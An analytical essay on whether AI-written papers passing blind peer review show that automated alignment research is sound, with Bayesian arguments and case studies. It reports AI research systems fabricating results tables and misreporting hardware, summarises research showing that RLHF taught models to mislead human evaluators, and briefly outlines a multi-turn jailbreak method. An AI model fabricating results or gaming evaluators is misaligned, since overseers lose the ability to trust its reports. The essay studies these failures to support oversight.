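# Why passing for human research in peer review is weak evidence that automated alignment work is sound

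## Peer review, research agents and the test of indistinguishability

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it. Until recently, reviewers could assume that a person had done the work. AI systems built on large language models can now take a machine-learning study from first idea to finished manuscript. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that reviewers at a conference workshop scored one such manuscript above the acceptance threshold. AI developers have also begun to use similar systems for alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Whether similar ratings for AI and human papers show that AI does research as well as humans depends a good deal on what reviewers look at.

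### How peer review works

An editor is the first to read a paper submitted to a journal. In *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions*, Skipper (2021), the editor in chief of *Nature*, describes the process there. A staff editor assesses how new the claims are and how well the evidence supports them, and rejects the paper if the support looks too weak. The remaining papers go to two or three outside specialists, or more when the work crosses disciplines. The authors revise and the reviewers read again, typically through several rounds, before the editor decides. Springer's *Peer Review Policy, Process and Guidance* requires at least two reviewers for research papers and lets editors depart from their advice. Many journals also use reviewers to judge whether a paper is important enough to publish. PLOS ONE's *Guidelines for Reviewers* drop that criterion but keep technical rigour and ethics,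 and set a target of ten days for the review.

Computer scientists publish their most prestigious work at conferences, which review thousands of papers on a fixed schedule. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, gave reviewers about three weeks to write reviews and about three more to discuss the papers with the authors and each other. At NeurIPS (2026), another large machine-learning conference, authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities. Authors may answer criticisms during the discussion but may not submit a revised paper. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, then makes the initial decision with a more senior chair.

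The number of submissions strains the supply of expert reviewers. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions, about double the year before. Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing, nearly always without pay. More than half of the researchers in a recent survey reported using AI tools when reviewing, so a human reviewer's verdict on an AI-generated paper may come partly from AI.

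A workshop is a smaller meeting on a single theme that runs alongside a main conference, and its bar is deliberately lower. Under the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, main-conference papers need strong support for their claims, while workshop papers may present ideas that have only partial support or are still in progress. One workshop series at ICLR, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collects negative results. Its *Reviewer Guidelines* for 2026 limit submissions to four pages, or two for "tiny papers", and reviewers judge rigour, novelty, clarity and fit with the theme. Yamada and colleagues note that the 2025 edition accepted 70 per cent of its submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference that year. A claim that a paper passed peer review is therefore hard to weigh without knowing the venue.

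### What reviewers receive and what they check

Reviewers mostly receive just the paper. At NeurIPS that means one PDF with up to nine pages of main text, followed by references, any appendices and a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and ethics. The organisers encourage authors to add a compressed file of code and data, but reviewers don't have to open it. ICLR likewise tells reviewers that they need not read supplementary material, and the workshop makes even the appendix optional. Journals vary more. Springer expects its reviewers to look at all the data submitted with a manuscript, including the supplementary files. In its *Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers* (2017), which many publishers follow, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises reviewers to find out before they start whether the journal expects them to review raw data, which implies that some journals don't.

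Conferences do ask reviewers about correctness. ICLR gives them four questions: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and placed in the literature, whether the results support the claims, and how much the work matters. The question about support explicitly covers whether the results are correct. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, has reviewers rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality out of four, then give an overall recommendation from one to six.

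But reviewers mostly judge correctness from the paper alone. They can see that an experiment lacks a control group, that a conclusion goes beyond the results in a table, or that a proof skips a step. They cannot see a bug in the program that produced the table unless it left odd numbers behind. They may not check even the paper itself closely. ICML asks reviewers to rate their confidence on a five-point scale. Reviewers who choose any of the three lowest grades admit that they did not carefully check the mathematics or other details, and only those who choose the top grade affirm that they did. For theory papers, NeurIPS does not expect reviewers to verify every line of a proof, though they should examine the core arguments closely enough to have high confidence in them.

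Reviewers are not ordinarily expected to rerun a paper's experiments. Springer asks them whether the authors describe their methods in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the results. In 2020 the multimedia conference ACM MM ran a separate reproducibility review, in which at least two reviewers worked as a team, talked with the authors and received their code, datasets and scripts. A conference paper can pass the usual three-week review without going through a reproducibility review.

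Reviewers also don't go looking for fraud. COPE asks them to report irregularities to the editor rather than investigate on their own. In *Fraud and Peer Review* (2022), an interview in The Scholarly Kitchen, the historian Melinda Baldwin argues that peer review "is not set up to detect fraud", because most referees start by assuming that the authors are telling the truth about what they did. Gallagher's *Fraud* quotes the *Lancet* editor Richard Horton making a similar point after the journal had published an invented study. He said that review is good at catching poor design but was not designed to catch fabrication. Several editors who commented on Baldwin's interview partly disagreed. They had seen reviewers catch fraud in cases that stayed confidential, and they suspected that the public record understates how well review detects it. They may well be right, but referees still start from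 the assumption that somebody really ran the experiments in a manuscript.

### Alignment research and how a machine does it

Sycophancy is a convenient example of an alignment problem. A sycophantic chatbot answers a question correctly, then abandons its answer when the user expresses a different belief. A researcher who wants to reduce this might assemble questions with known answers and count how often the model abandons a correct answer under pressure, then retrain it on conversations in which the assistant politely keeps to its answer, and count again. The researcher also needs to check whether the improvement carries over to other kinds of questions, and whether the model has become worse at unrelated tasks such as arithmetic. This work can go wrong in many ways. For example, some of the test questions may have slipped into the training data, or the model may have learned to resist every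 correction, including justified ones.

Even a clean result on such a test is indirect evidence. Developers want to know how a model will behave in use, perhaps with far more power to do damage than today's models have. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that nobody can safely find out by giving an advanced system the chance to cause serious harm and watching what it does. Alignment researchers therefore rely on proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and must judge what the results imply for the system they care about.

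An automated research pipeline is a program that uses language models to carry out the stages of a study in order. The AI Scientist, which Yamada and colleagues built, is a fairly complete example.

1. Idea: a model proposes research directions within a field that the user names, each with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. The system searches the literature and drops proposals that lie too close to existing papers.
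2. Code: a model writes the program for the experiment. If the program crashes, the system keeps the error message, and a later attempt tries to repair the fault.
3. Experiment: the system runs many variants as a branching tree. It begins with a crude prototype, tunes the settings, carries out the main study and finally removes components one by one to see which of them matter. At the end of each stage a model picks the most promising branch as the starting point for the next, and the system leaves the others behind.
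4. Analysis: the system repeats runs from different random starting points, calculates averages and spreads, and draws plots. A model that can read images criticises the plots, for example for a missing legend.
5. Paper: a model writes the manuscript in a standard conference format, using the stored results and plots, and searches for works to cite.
6. Review: a model writes five independent reviews under the NeurIPS guidelines, and a further pass combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

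The process takes from several hours to more than fifteen. Its final step deserves some caution, because Yamada and colleagues validated the automated reviewer by comparing its decisions with those of real conferences. Success in that comparison means the reviewer predicts acceptance, not that the papers it accepts are correct.

An automated alignment researcher, or AAR, is an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments with little human direction. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic used the name for copies of its Claude model that worked in parallel on one alignment problem, and suggested that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them. Such agents need not follow the order above. In the pipeline described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner,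 2026), each agent writes a short paper about its method before it trains anything. The system freezes the paper so that the agent cannot change it to fit the outcome. Another model compares the paper with the code and rejects the method if the two differ materially. A separate evaluator then scores the trained model on test questions that the agent never sees. Here the evidence for a result comes from that score and from checks on the code, and the paper mainly helps people follow what the agent did.

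Both designs produce a manuscript and research records, which are the data, code, execution logs and discarded runs behind the paper. For each branch of its tree, the AI Scientist stores the script, any error messages, the running time, the measured results and whether the code worked. The discarded runs matter because a system that tries many variants and writes up the best will sometimes write up a lucky one, and a reader cannot tell how many others there were unless the paper reports it. An automated pipeline could supply all of these records with almost no extra work, but ordinary conference review does not require reviewers to examine them.

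### What the test measures

A system passes an indistinguishability test when reviewers cannot tell its papers from human papers, or when they rate its papers as highly as human ones. The idea comes from Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether a questioner can tell its answers from a person's. Yamada and colleagues refer to an "AI Scientist Turing Test" when they describe submitting machine-written papers to blind review. Such a test tends to conflate three separate questions: whether the text looks human, whether reviewers would accept it, and whether its conclusions are true.

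A paper can pass for human work and be accepted even though its main result is wrong. Suppose an AAR reports that a new training method halves sycophancy, but some of the test questions had leaked into its training data. The prose is fluent, the method has a sensible motivation and the gain is large. A reviewer has no reason to suspect a machine and fairly good reason to recommend acceptance, yet the method may do nothing for questions the model has not seen. The leak would be visible in the data files, but the reviewer was not required to open them. A careful study of a small effect, meanwhile, can be entirely correct and still be rejected by a venue that selects for importance, which is presumably why ICML tells reviewers to assess soundness separately from impact. Clumsy, repetitive prose might also reveal at once that a machine wrote a paper, even if all its numbers are correct.

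A paper is sound if its main conclusions follow from work that was actually done, and done correctly. This is a stricter standard than the soundness score on a review form, which records what a reader could judge from the manuscript. Fabricated data or a bug in the code makes a paper unsound, however high its score. A sound paper can still reach a false conclusion, for instance because of an unlucky sample, but soundness is what makes a conclusion worth relying on.

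Research competence is the ability to reliably reach correct, well-supported conclusions, not merely to produce papers that appear to do so. Because competence requires reliability, it has to be judged across everything a system produces, including its failures. A single accepted paper is weak evidence of competence if someone selected it from a large number.

People disagree about how much passing an indistinguishability test should raise confidence that a system's papers are sound. The question is especially important for alignment papers, because a developer may rely on them when deciding whether a model is safe to release. One view is that human scientists have to pass blind review, so a system that passes it has shown research competence. Sceptics answer that reviewers judge a written account and miss many of the faults behind it, so a pass shows little about the work itself. Bowkis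 and colleagues argue that alignment results need more than the approval of even careful experts, because human judgement is systematically flawed on some of the tasks that matter most and the mistake might be discovered only after a dangerous system was in use.

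## The view that passing blind review shows competence

Yamada and colleagues describe blind review as "perhaps the ultimate and fairest test" of their AI Scientist. The argument is that a system that passes on the same terms as a doctoral student deserves the same credit. People who hold this view need only believe that an incompetent researcher would rarely win reviewers' approval, not that reviewers are infallible.

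### The AI Scientist at a workshop

In 2025 the team submitted three of the system's manuscripts to ICLR's "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" workshop, which reviewed 43 papers in all. The conference leadership, the workshop organisers and a university ethics board had agreed to the experiment. Reviewers knew that a few submissions came from an AI system but not which ones, and they could decline to review papers that might be machine-written. Nobody edited the manuscripts.

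People chose which papers to submit, though. The system produced 25 ideas in core machine learning and another 136 for practical applications. The team picked three of these ideas, then one experimental attempt and one write-up for each. They checked whether each idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and matched the idea, and whether the formatting was right. The system produced 37 write-ups across the three topics, and the paper that succeeded was one of 24 on its topic. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company behind the system, reported in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that its staff submitted the three papers they thought were the best. Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would have written the same three papers without any selection, alongside many weaker ones. That is a fair answer to anyone who suspects that humans did the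 research, but it is less help in judging competence, which also depends on how the other 34 write-ups would have fared.

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6. The average, 6.33, was above the workshop's usual acceptance threshold and in roughly the top 45 per cent of submissions. The other two papers scored below the threshold. The team withdrew all three, as it had promised to do whatever the outcome, so none reached the final stage of review, where the organisers could have overruled the scores. The organisers told the team that they would very probably have accepted the first paper. The workshop accepted about 70 per cent of submissions, so one success in three is a poor rate, although three papers are too few to support a strong conclusion.

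The successful paper reported a negative result about an LSTM, a type of neural network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. The network's task was to work out short sums such as 3 + 5. The AI Scientist added a penalty for large jumps between the network's representations of successive symbols, intended to help it combine familiar parts in new ways. The penalty didn't help and sometimes did harm. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 liked the idea and the comparisons with a baseline, but wanted more intuition about why the penalty should work. Reviewers also asked for tests on other kinds of network and other tasks.

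The team then reviewed the three papers itself, as if for the main ICLR conference. It judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference. In the successful paper it found several errors that a careful reader could have caught. The AI Scientist had credited the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of the 1997 paper that introduced it. An appendix described a second network as performing about as well as the baseline, although the plot beside it showed that network at 100 per cent accuracy, well above the baseline.

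Other faults were visible only in the code. The manuscript implied that the penalty applied to the LSTM's hidden states, which are its running memory of the sequence, but the code applied it to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual symbols. The reviewer who gave the 7 repeated the manuscript's error when summarising the method, as any reader without the code would have.

The most serious fault was that the program drew training and test questions at random from the same small set of sums and never removed duplicates. When the team regenerated the data ten times, it found that about 57 per cent of the test set overlapped with the training set. The true share was probably higher. The team's check used nine digits and two operators, which allow only 162 different questions, and 1,000 random training questions would include nearly all of them. Counting each repeated test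 question only once gives a figure of about 57 per cent. In either case, a test made up largely of training questions is a poor measure of whether a network can generalise, which was the subject of the paper. Yamada and colleagues say that the overlap could affect the reliability of the results, which seems to understate the problem. They also advise against taking the system's papers at face value and suggest treating them as hints of promising ideas.

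A defender of blind review could still reasonably reply that nobody inspected the code behind the workshop's 40 other papers with the same care, and that some of them may have had faults just as bad. The experiment shows that an apparently unsound paper got good scores, but not whether machine-written papers with good scores are unsound more often than human-written ones.

### An automated stand-in for the reviewers

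Human reviewers can't score hundreds of machine-written papers, so the team used the Automated Reviewer, the last step of the AI Scientist's pipeline. OpenAI's language model o4-mini writes five reviews, each scoring soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality, then acts as area chair and writes a meta-review with the decision. The Automated Reviewer doesn't search the literature or look at execution logs, because the team wanted it to work from the finished paper, as human reviewers typically do.

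To test it, the team compared its decisions with ICLR's. The model's training data might have included papers from 2017 to 2024 and their outcomes, so the team tested papers from 2025 separately. The figures for human reviewers come from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees independently judged the same submissions.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
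|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 66% | 52% | 17% |
| Rejecting every paper | 50% | 0% | 100% |

"Accuracy" here means agreement with acceptance decisions. A false positive is a paper that the conference rejected and the Automated Reviewer accepted, and a false negative is the reverse. In the human row, one committee's decisions are the standard for judging the other's. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects.

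The totals are similar, but the human committee was strict and the Automated Reviewer was lenient. The human committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee had accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected in 2025. The Automated Reviewer's approval is therefore less informative. It was about 1.6 times as likely to accept a paper that ICLR had accepted as one that ICLR had rejected, while the equivalent likelihood ratio for the human committee was about 2.8. The human committee and the Automated Reviewer also judged different papers, and ICLR's accepted papers were final versions, which their authors had been able to improve after review, whereas the rejected ones were original submissions. Sakana AI (2026) relies on the totals when it suggests that the Automated Reviewer is as reliable as human reviewers.

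With its normal instructions, which set the standard of a leading conference, the Automated Reviewer rejected all three submissions. After the team recalibrated it for a workshop, it passed only the one that the workshop's human reviewers had passed.

Yamada and colleagues used the automated reviewer mainly to measure progress. They had it score papers that the AI Scientist wrote with a succession of language models, and found that papers scored higher when the model was newer or used more computation per paper. They expect many of the system's failures to disappear as models improve, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable than those in the experiment. This expected improvement is an important part of the optimistic case. But because the reviewer predicts acceptance, its rising scores are evidence that papers are becoming more acceptable, and they are evidence of greater soundness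 only if soundness rises with acceptability.

### Stronger results

Another system passed a more selective review in the same year. ACL (2025), the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions to its main conference, including one from Zochi, a research agent built by the company Intology. According to Intology's announcement, reposted on LessWrong as *zochi publishes a paper*, the paper's meta-review score of 4 placed it in the top 8.2 per cent of submissions. The paper was about jailbreaking, which means getting a language model to produce content it has been trained to refuse. Zochi's method uses a program that tries many multi-turn conversations in parallel and builds on the model's partial concessions. It succeeded against GPT-4 in 97 per cent of cases.

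People helped Zochi more than they helped the AI Scientist. They gave it the topic of new jailbreaking methods, made the figures, formatted citations and corrected small writing errors. They verified all the results and code before submission, and wrote the replies to the reviewers. According to Intology, the ideas and experiments were Zochi's own, and the acceptance is good evidence that they interested experts in a competitive field. It is weaker evidence of how often Zochi's unchecked results are right, because Intology's staff had already done the checking that reviewers usually don't do.

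The same difficulty affects a more recent acceptance. In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), researchers used their system to extend a method for training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard training procedure. ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, accepted the resulting paper as a main conference talk. The researchers had already thoroughly verified and edited the manuscript, and they present it as their own work, done with the system as a tool.

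In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report what may be the most impressive scores of the year. Their system, from Google, took 107 research problems from recent papers at leading venues and improved on the best human result in 86 of them. Two automated reviewers rated its papers higher on average than accepted papers at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. However, no human committee judged the papers blind, and one of the two reviewers was the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns against relying on alone. A separate audit, of a kind an ordinary conference reviewer wouldn't have done, is much better evidence of the system's competence than these scores. Nam and colleagues reran the code to confirm every reported number, compared the written methods with the programs, and found no invented references among 1,814.

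### From acceptance to competence

Much of this view's appeal is that it treats people and machines equally. It looks like prejudice to credit a person for an accepted paper but not a machine for an equally good one. Universities hire and promote scientists largely on their publications, and nobody reruns a candidate's experiments before offering a job. Eliot Cowan founded Autoscience, whose research agent Carl wrote a workshop paper on predicting when a language model will refuse a request. He told R&D World that peer review builds credibility for automated researchers "just like human scientists build credibility".

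This view holds only if a favourable review carries as much information about a machine's paper as about a person's. Reviewers can see only some of a paper's possible faults, so the faults they can't see must be about equally common in both. That is doubtful, because a human author normally knows whether an experiment took place and has a career to lose by inventing one. Yamada and colleagues report that early versions of the AI Scientist made up whole tables of results when they lacked the data, and that the system still sometimes misreported which hardware it had used. Newer systems may well do better, but someone has to check the underlying experiments to find out.

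One large study gives this view some support. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran an automated research system for 417 hours and released all 166 papers it wrote. Volunteers reviewed 140 of them on a scale from 0 to 10, with 6 as the bar for acceptance, and also checked for problems such as fabricated results or invented citations. They flagged such problems in 43.5 per cent of the reviews that gave a paper 0, but in only 2 per cent of those that gave it 6. If dishonest or careless work could easily earn high scores, the gap should have been smaller.

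The implications for blind review are less clear. The volunteers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they could check the claims against the code, logs and raw data. The same person also scored each paper and decided whether to flag it, and anyone who finds a fabricated result will naturally mark the paper down. A flawed paper whose faults went unnoticed would have counted among the clean, high-scoring ones.

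Defenders of blind review can also point out that the alternatives are limited. Benchmarks mostly cover tasks with known answers, and replication is slow and expensive. Peer review can be applied to almost any scientific question, which is why Yamada and colleagues used it. But the best general test available may still not be good enough for a particular purpose. Defenders still have to assume that reviewers catch a useful share of serious faults, and a developer deciding whether to release a model needs that share to be larger than a workshop organiser does.

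Researchers have also begun to try alternatives. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a *Nature* news story, describes a "shadow evaluation" by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton. The team took the research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave each to an AI system, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit. The results were judged by the researchers who wrote the original papers, who were expected to have more knowledge and patience than a tired reviewer. The system handled the engineering well and ran hundreds of experiments, but its two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.8, is no longer the strongest available. The judges might also have been hard on a rival treatment of their own question. Still, the method suggests that stricter judges are available for open-ended research.

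A single acceptance could be luck, but a long run of them at selective venues would be much harder to explain that way. If a committee accepts 17 per cent of the papers that don't deserve it, which is the human false positive rate in the table, three undeserved acceptances in a row would happen about once in 200 attempts. This is a strong argument if the developer reports every submission and the committees' mistakes are independent of each other. But a developer who submitted 24 undeserving papers could expect about four acceptances and might report only those. The committees' mistakes also won't be independent if a system keeps making an error that doesn't show in the manuscript. For example, if its test questions always leak into its training data, every committee will miss the leak for the same reason, so later acceptances will add little evidence to the first.

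Two 2026 studies meet the first condition by reporting everything their systems produced. In the *FARS* deployment, 16 of the 140 reviewed papers reached an average score of 6. Fourteen of those had only one reviewer, and only two of the 95 papers with two or more reviews reached that score. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports five consecutive runs of a research agent that chose its own questions. Each run produced a complete paper with the records needed to recompute its results, and AI reviewers who read only the papers judged them at or near workshop level. These results are encouraging for a system running on a laptop, but the record is short and depends on AI judges.

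Jan Leike made a more fundamental argument, which bears directly on whether people can supervise automated alignment research at all. In the essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, argued that evaluating something is generally easier than producing it. Many mathematical problems seem to have solutions that are hard to find but quick to check. A shopper can tell which of two phones is better without being able to build either. Leike thought that reading and judging a paper likewise takes far less effort than doing the work behind it. If so, humans could leave much of alignment research to AI systems and check the results, even results they couldn't have produced themselves.

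Blind review is an example of this only if reviewers receive what they need to check the work and spend enough time checking it. In the mathematical case, the checker gets the whole solution and can verify each step, whereas a conference reviewer usually works from the paper alone. A study that took six months might need two weeks of careful checking. That would fit Leike's claim, but it is far more time than a volunteer with several other papers to review is likely to spend.

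## The view that passing blind review shows little

Sceptics can grant that reviewers are competent and reject many bad papers. Their complaint is that the verdict "accepted" carries little information about work that the reviewers never saw. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Acceptance is evidence that a paper is sound only to the extent that reviewers accept sound papers more often than unsound ones.
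2. Reviewers who work from the manuscript accept unsound papers fairly often, because many faults don't show in it.
3. A machine can write a convincing manuscript about bad work more easily than a person can, especially if its developer has selected or trained it to win approval.
4. Acceptance should therefore raise confidence in a machine's paper only a little, and by less than it would for a person's.

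The argument's opening step is hard to dispute because it is arithmetic. Researchers have planted errors in papers to study how often reviewers miss them. The claim about machines is the most contestable part.

### How far an acceptance should move a reader

The likelihood ratio of an acceptance is the share of sound papers that reviewers accept divided by the share of unsound papers that they accept. If they accept 60 per cent of sound papers and 20 per cent of unsound ones, the ratio is 3. If they accept both at the same rate, the ratio is 1 and acceptance carries no information. Bayes' rule then gives the effect on a reader's confidence:

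odds after acceptance = odds before acceptance × likelihood ratio

The odds that a paper is sound are the chance that it is sound divided by the chance that it isn't, so a 10 per cent chance corresponds to odds of 1 to 9.

Suppose that 10 per cent of a system's papers are sound. In the comparison by Yamada and colleagues, the human committee's ratio was 0.48/0.17, or about 2.8. If that ratio also held for sound and unsound papers, acceptance would raise the odds that a paper is sound from 0.11 to 0.31, a probability of about 24 per cent. About three in four accepted papers would still be unsound. The Automated Reviewer's ratio on 2025 papers, 0.83/0.52 or about 1.6, would raise the probability only to about 15 per cent. Raising it from 10 to 90 per cent would take a ratio of 81, which would require five acceptances in a row from human committees whose mistakes were independent.

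Even these ratios measure how well one committee agrees with another, not how often either is right. Measured against the truth, the ratio for soundness could be higher than 2.8, because two committees that make independent mistakes will disagree with each other more than either disagrees with the truth. But if both committees miss the same faults, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are.

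Faults that don't show in the manuscript are the obvious example. Suppose that half of the unsound papers have such faults, and that reviewers accept 48 per cent of these, the same rate as for sound papers, but only 17 per cent of the other unsound papers. They then accept 32.5 per cent of unsound papers overall, and the ratio of the acceptance rate for sound papers to that for unsound ones falls to about 1.5.

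| Probability before review | After a human committee accepts (ratio 2.8) | After the Automated Reviewer accepts (ratio 1.6) | After a human committee accepts, if half of unsound papers have hidden faults (ratio 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 15% | 14% |
| 50% | 74% | 61% | 60% |
| 90% | 96% | 93% | 93% |

The starting probability matters more than the verdict. The figure of 10 per cent is only an assumption, and it may well be too low for a good system in late 2026. A review form doesn't provide the right figure, so somebody has to estimate it by inspecting a fair sample of the system's papers. A developer who has done that already knows most of what the review was supposed to reveal.

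### Lenient venues and repeated tries

At the workshop that reviewed the AI Scientist's papers, an average paper had about a 70 per cent chance of acceptance, so three average papers would get at least one acceptance 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.3³). They would do as badly as the AI Scientist's three, or worse, about 22 per cent of the time.

Acceptance by a venue that takes most submissions can't raise confidence in a paper by much. If 10 of 100 submissions were sound and the workshop accepted its usual 70 per cent, it would accept at least 60 unsound papers, so at most one in seven accepted papers would be sound. At a main conference that accepts 32 per cent, at most about one in three would be.

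Repeated submissions weaken the evidence further if the developer reports only the successes. Suppose a system's papers are either all sound or all unsound, and committees have the human error rates above. If the developer submits one paper and it is accepted, the likelihood ratio is 2.8. If the developer submits three and announces that at least one was accepted, the ratio is 2.0. With ten submissions it is 1.2, because even a system whose papers are all unsound would get at least one accepted about 84 per cent of the time.

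### When a weak judge finds no difference

A system passes an indistinguishability test when the judge fails to find a difference, so every system would pass if the judge decided by tossing a coin. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a difference that exists, and a study with low power will usually find no difference even when there is one.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they try to show that a new drug works by showing that it does as well as an established one. The FDA, the US drug regulator, warns in guidance that an international working group completed in 2000 that such similarity is evidence only if the established drug worked in that trial. Two treatments also look alike when neither has any effect. The guidance uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one.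 Similarly, matching peer review scores suggest similar soundness only if the reviewers would have given unsound papers lower scores.

Even if reviewers judge soundness moderately well, detecting a difference between human and machine papers takes a large sample. Suppose that 60 per cent of human papers are sound but only 30 per cent of machine papers are. An investigator who could check soundness directly would need about 40 papers of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this gap at the 5 per cent significance level. An investigator who had only the verdicts of human committees would see acceptance rates of about 36 and 26 per cent, and would need about 380 papers of each kind. If half of the unsound papers had hidden faults, the investigator would need about 1,700 of each. The AI Scientist experiment had three machine papers and 40 others, so it could hardly have detected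 even a gap this large.

Organisers could make this kind of test more informative by mixing in papers with known, serious faults. If reviewers scored those papers as highly as the rest, good scores for the machine's papers would be very weak evidence that its work is sound.

### Why acceptance may say less about a machine

The likelihood ratio depends on both who wrote the papers and who reviewed them. The human error rates come from 2021, when reviewers were still reading papers by people. A person who writes a clear technical account of an experiment usually understands it, because it is hard to learn the vocabulary, notation and standard objections without having done similar work. To fake a study convincingly, a person has to make the tables agree with one another, make the noise look natural, and answer reviewers' questions about details that never existed. For a small study, this might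 be nearly as much work as running the experiment, and it also puts the person's career at risk. So when the author is a person, a reviewer who treats a competent manuscript as a sign of competent work will often be right.

A language model can write as fluently about a failed experiment as about a successful one, with almost no extra effort. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found evidence that good prose has lost value as a signal. They analysed 2.1 million preprints and used word patterns in the abstracts to identify those probably written with a language model's help. More complex writing was associated with a worse chance of publication among these papers, but a better chance among the rest. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024.

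The study is less damaging to peer review than it may seem. Its data end in June 2024, and it cannot show that language models caused the change. More importantly, Kusumegi and colleagues used publication as their measure of quality, so they found that reviewers marked down many papers with elaborate prose. The reviewers do not seem to have been badly fooled by it. *ScientistOne* (2026) reports a similar result from an automated reviewer that could search the literature. The reviewer gave 15 papers by the AI Scientist an average of 3.1 for clarity but only 1.5 for soundness, and accepted none of them. However, it could detect unsound work only where the weakness showed in the text. A fault confined to the code would presumably not have changed either score.

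More generally, a test designed for people may not work for machines. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that an exam can measure a language model's understanding only if the model misunderstands concepts in the same ways people do. Examiners choose a few questions that a confused student would get wrong, but a model that is confused in a different way may still get them all right. Peer review plausibly has the same weakness. Reviewers have learned to look for the mistakes their colleagues make, such as a missing baseline or an overstated conclusion, but have had little reason to ask whether the results table came from the program described in the methods section.

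This doesn't imply that machine papers are worse than human ones. A machine has no career to advance by cheating, and a well-built pipeline may make fewer coding errors than a tired student. If so, its papers should start with a higher probability of being sound.

### Selecting and training for approval

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start to optimise for it. A developer can optimise for approval in peer review in at least two ways, by selecting the papers most likely to be approved or by training a system to write papers that reviewers approve.

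Passing peer review is weaker evidence that a paper is sound if the paper has already been screened for the faults that reviewers can spot. Suppose a system writes 100 papers, of which 10 are sound, 45 have faults that a reader could spot and 45 have hidden faults. The developer runs them all through an automated reviewer that removes every paper with a visible fault, which raises the share of sound papers from 10 per cent to 18 per cent. A human committee that then reads the remaining 55 papers can't spot the hidden faults, so it accepts sound and unsound papers at the same rate. The share of sound papers among those it accepts is still 18 per cent. An outsider who didn't know about the filter, and who applied the usual ratio of 2.8 to these papers, would be overconfident that they were sound.

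Training can do more harm, because it can change what the faults look like. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* on two tasks, answering questions about a long passage and writing short programs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that score well on a stand-in for human raters. For the questions, the stand-in was a model trained on human judgements, either of similar answers or of chatbot conversations in general. For the programs, it was a pair of simple tests like the ones people tended to write. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

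After training, the outputs were hardly any more likely to be correct, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of them. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, rose sharply. This rate also limits the likelihood ratio, which would reach its maximum only if evaluators approved every correct output.

| Task and training signal | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Highest possible ratio before | Highest possible ratio after |
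|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Programs, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 3.4 | 2.1 |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazy, but these programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests they wrote. On the questions, the trained model had become better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the model misled people far less and its answers improved, so the damage seems to come from the training target rather than from training itself.

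The experiment used models that are small by current standards, and judging a short program in ten minutes is quite different from reviewing a paper over two weeks, so it does not establish how large the effect would be for a research system. Still, a developer who adjusts such a system until an automated reviewer's scores go up is doing something similar, perhaps without meaning to. Scores can also rise without any change to the science. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that having a language model rewrite papers raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points.

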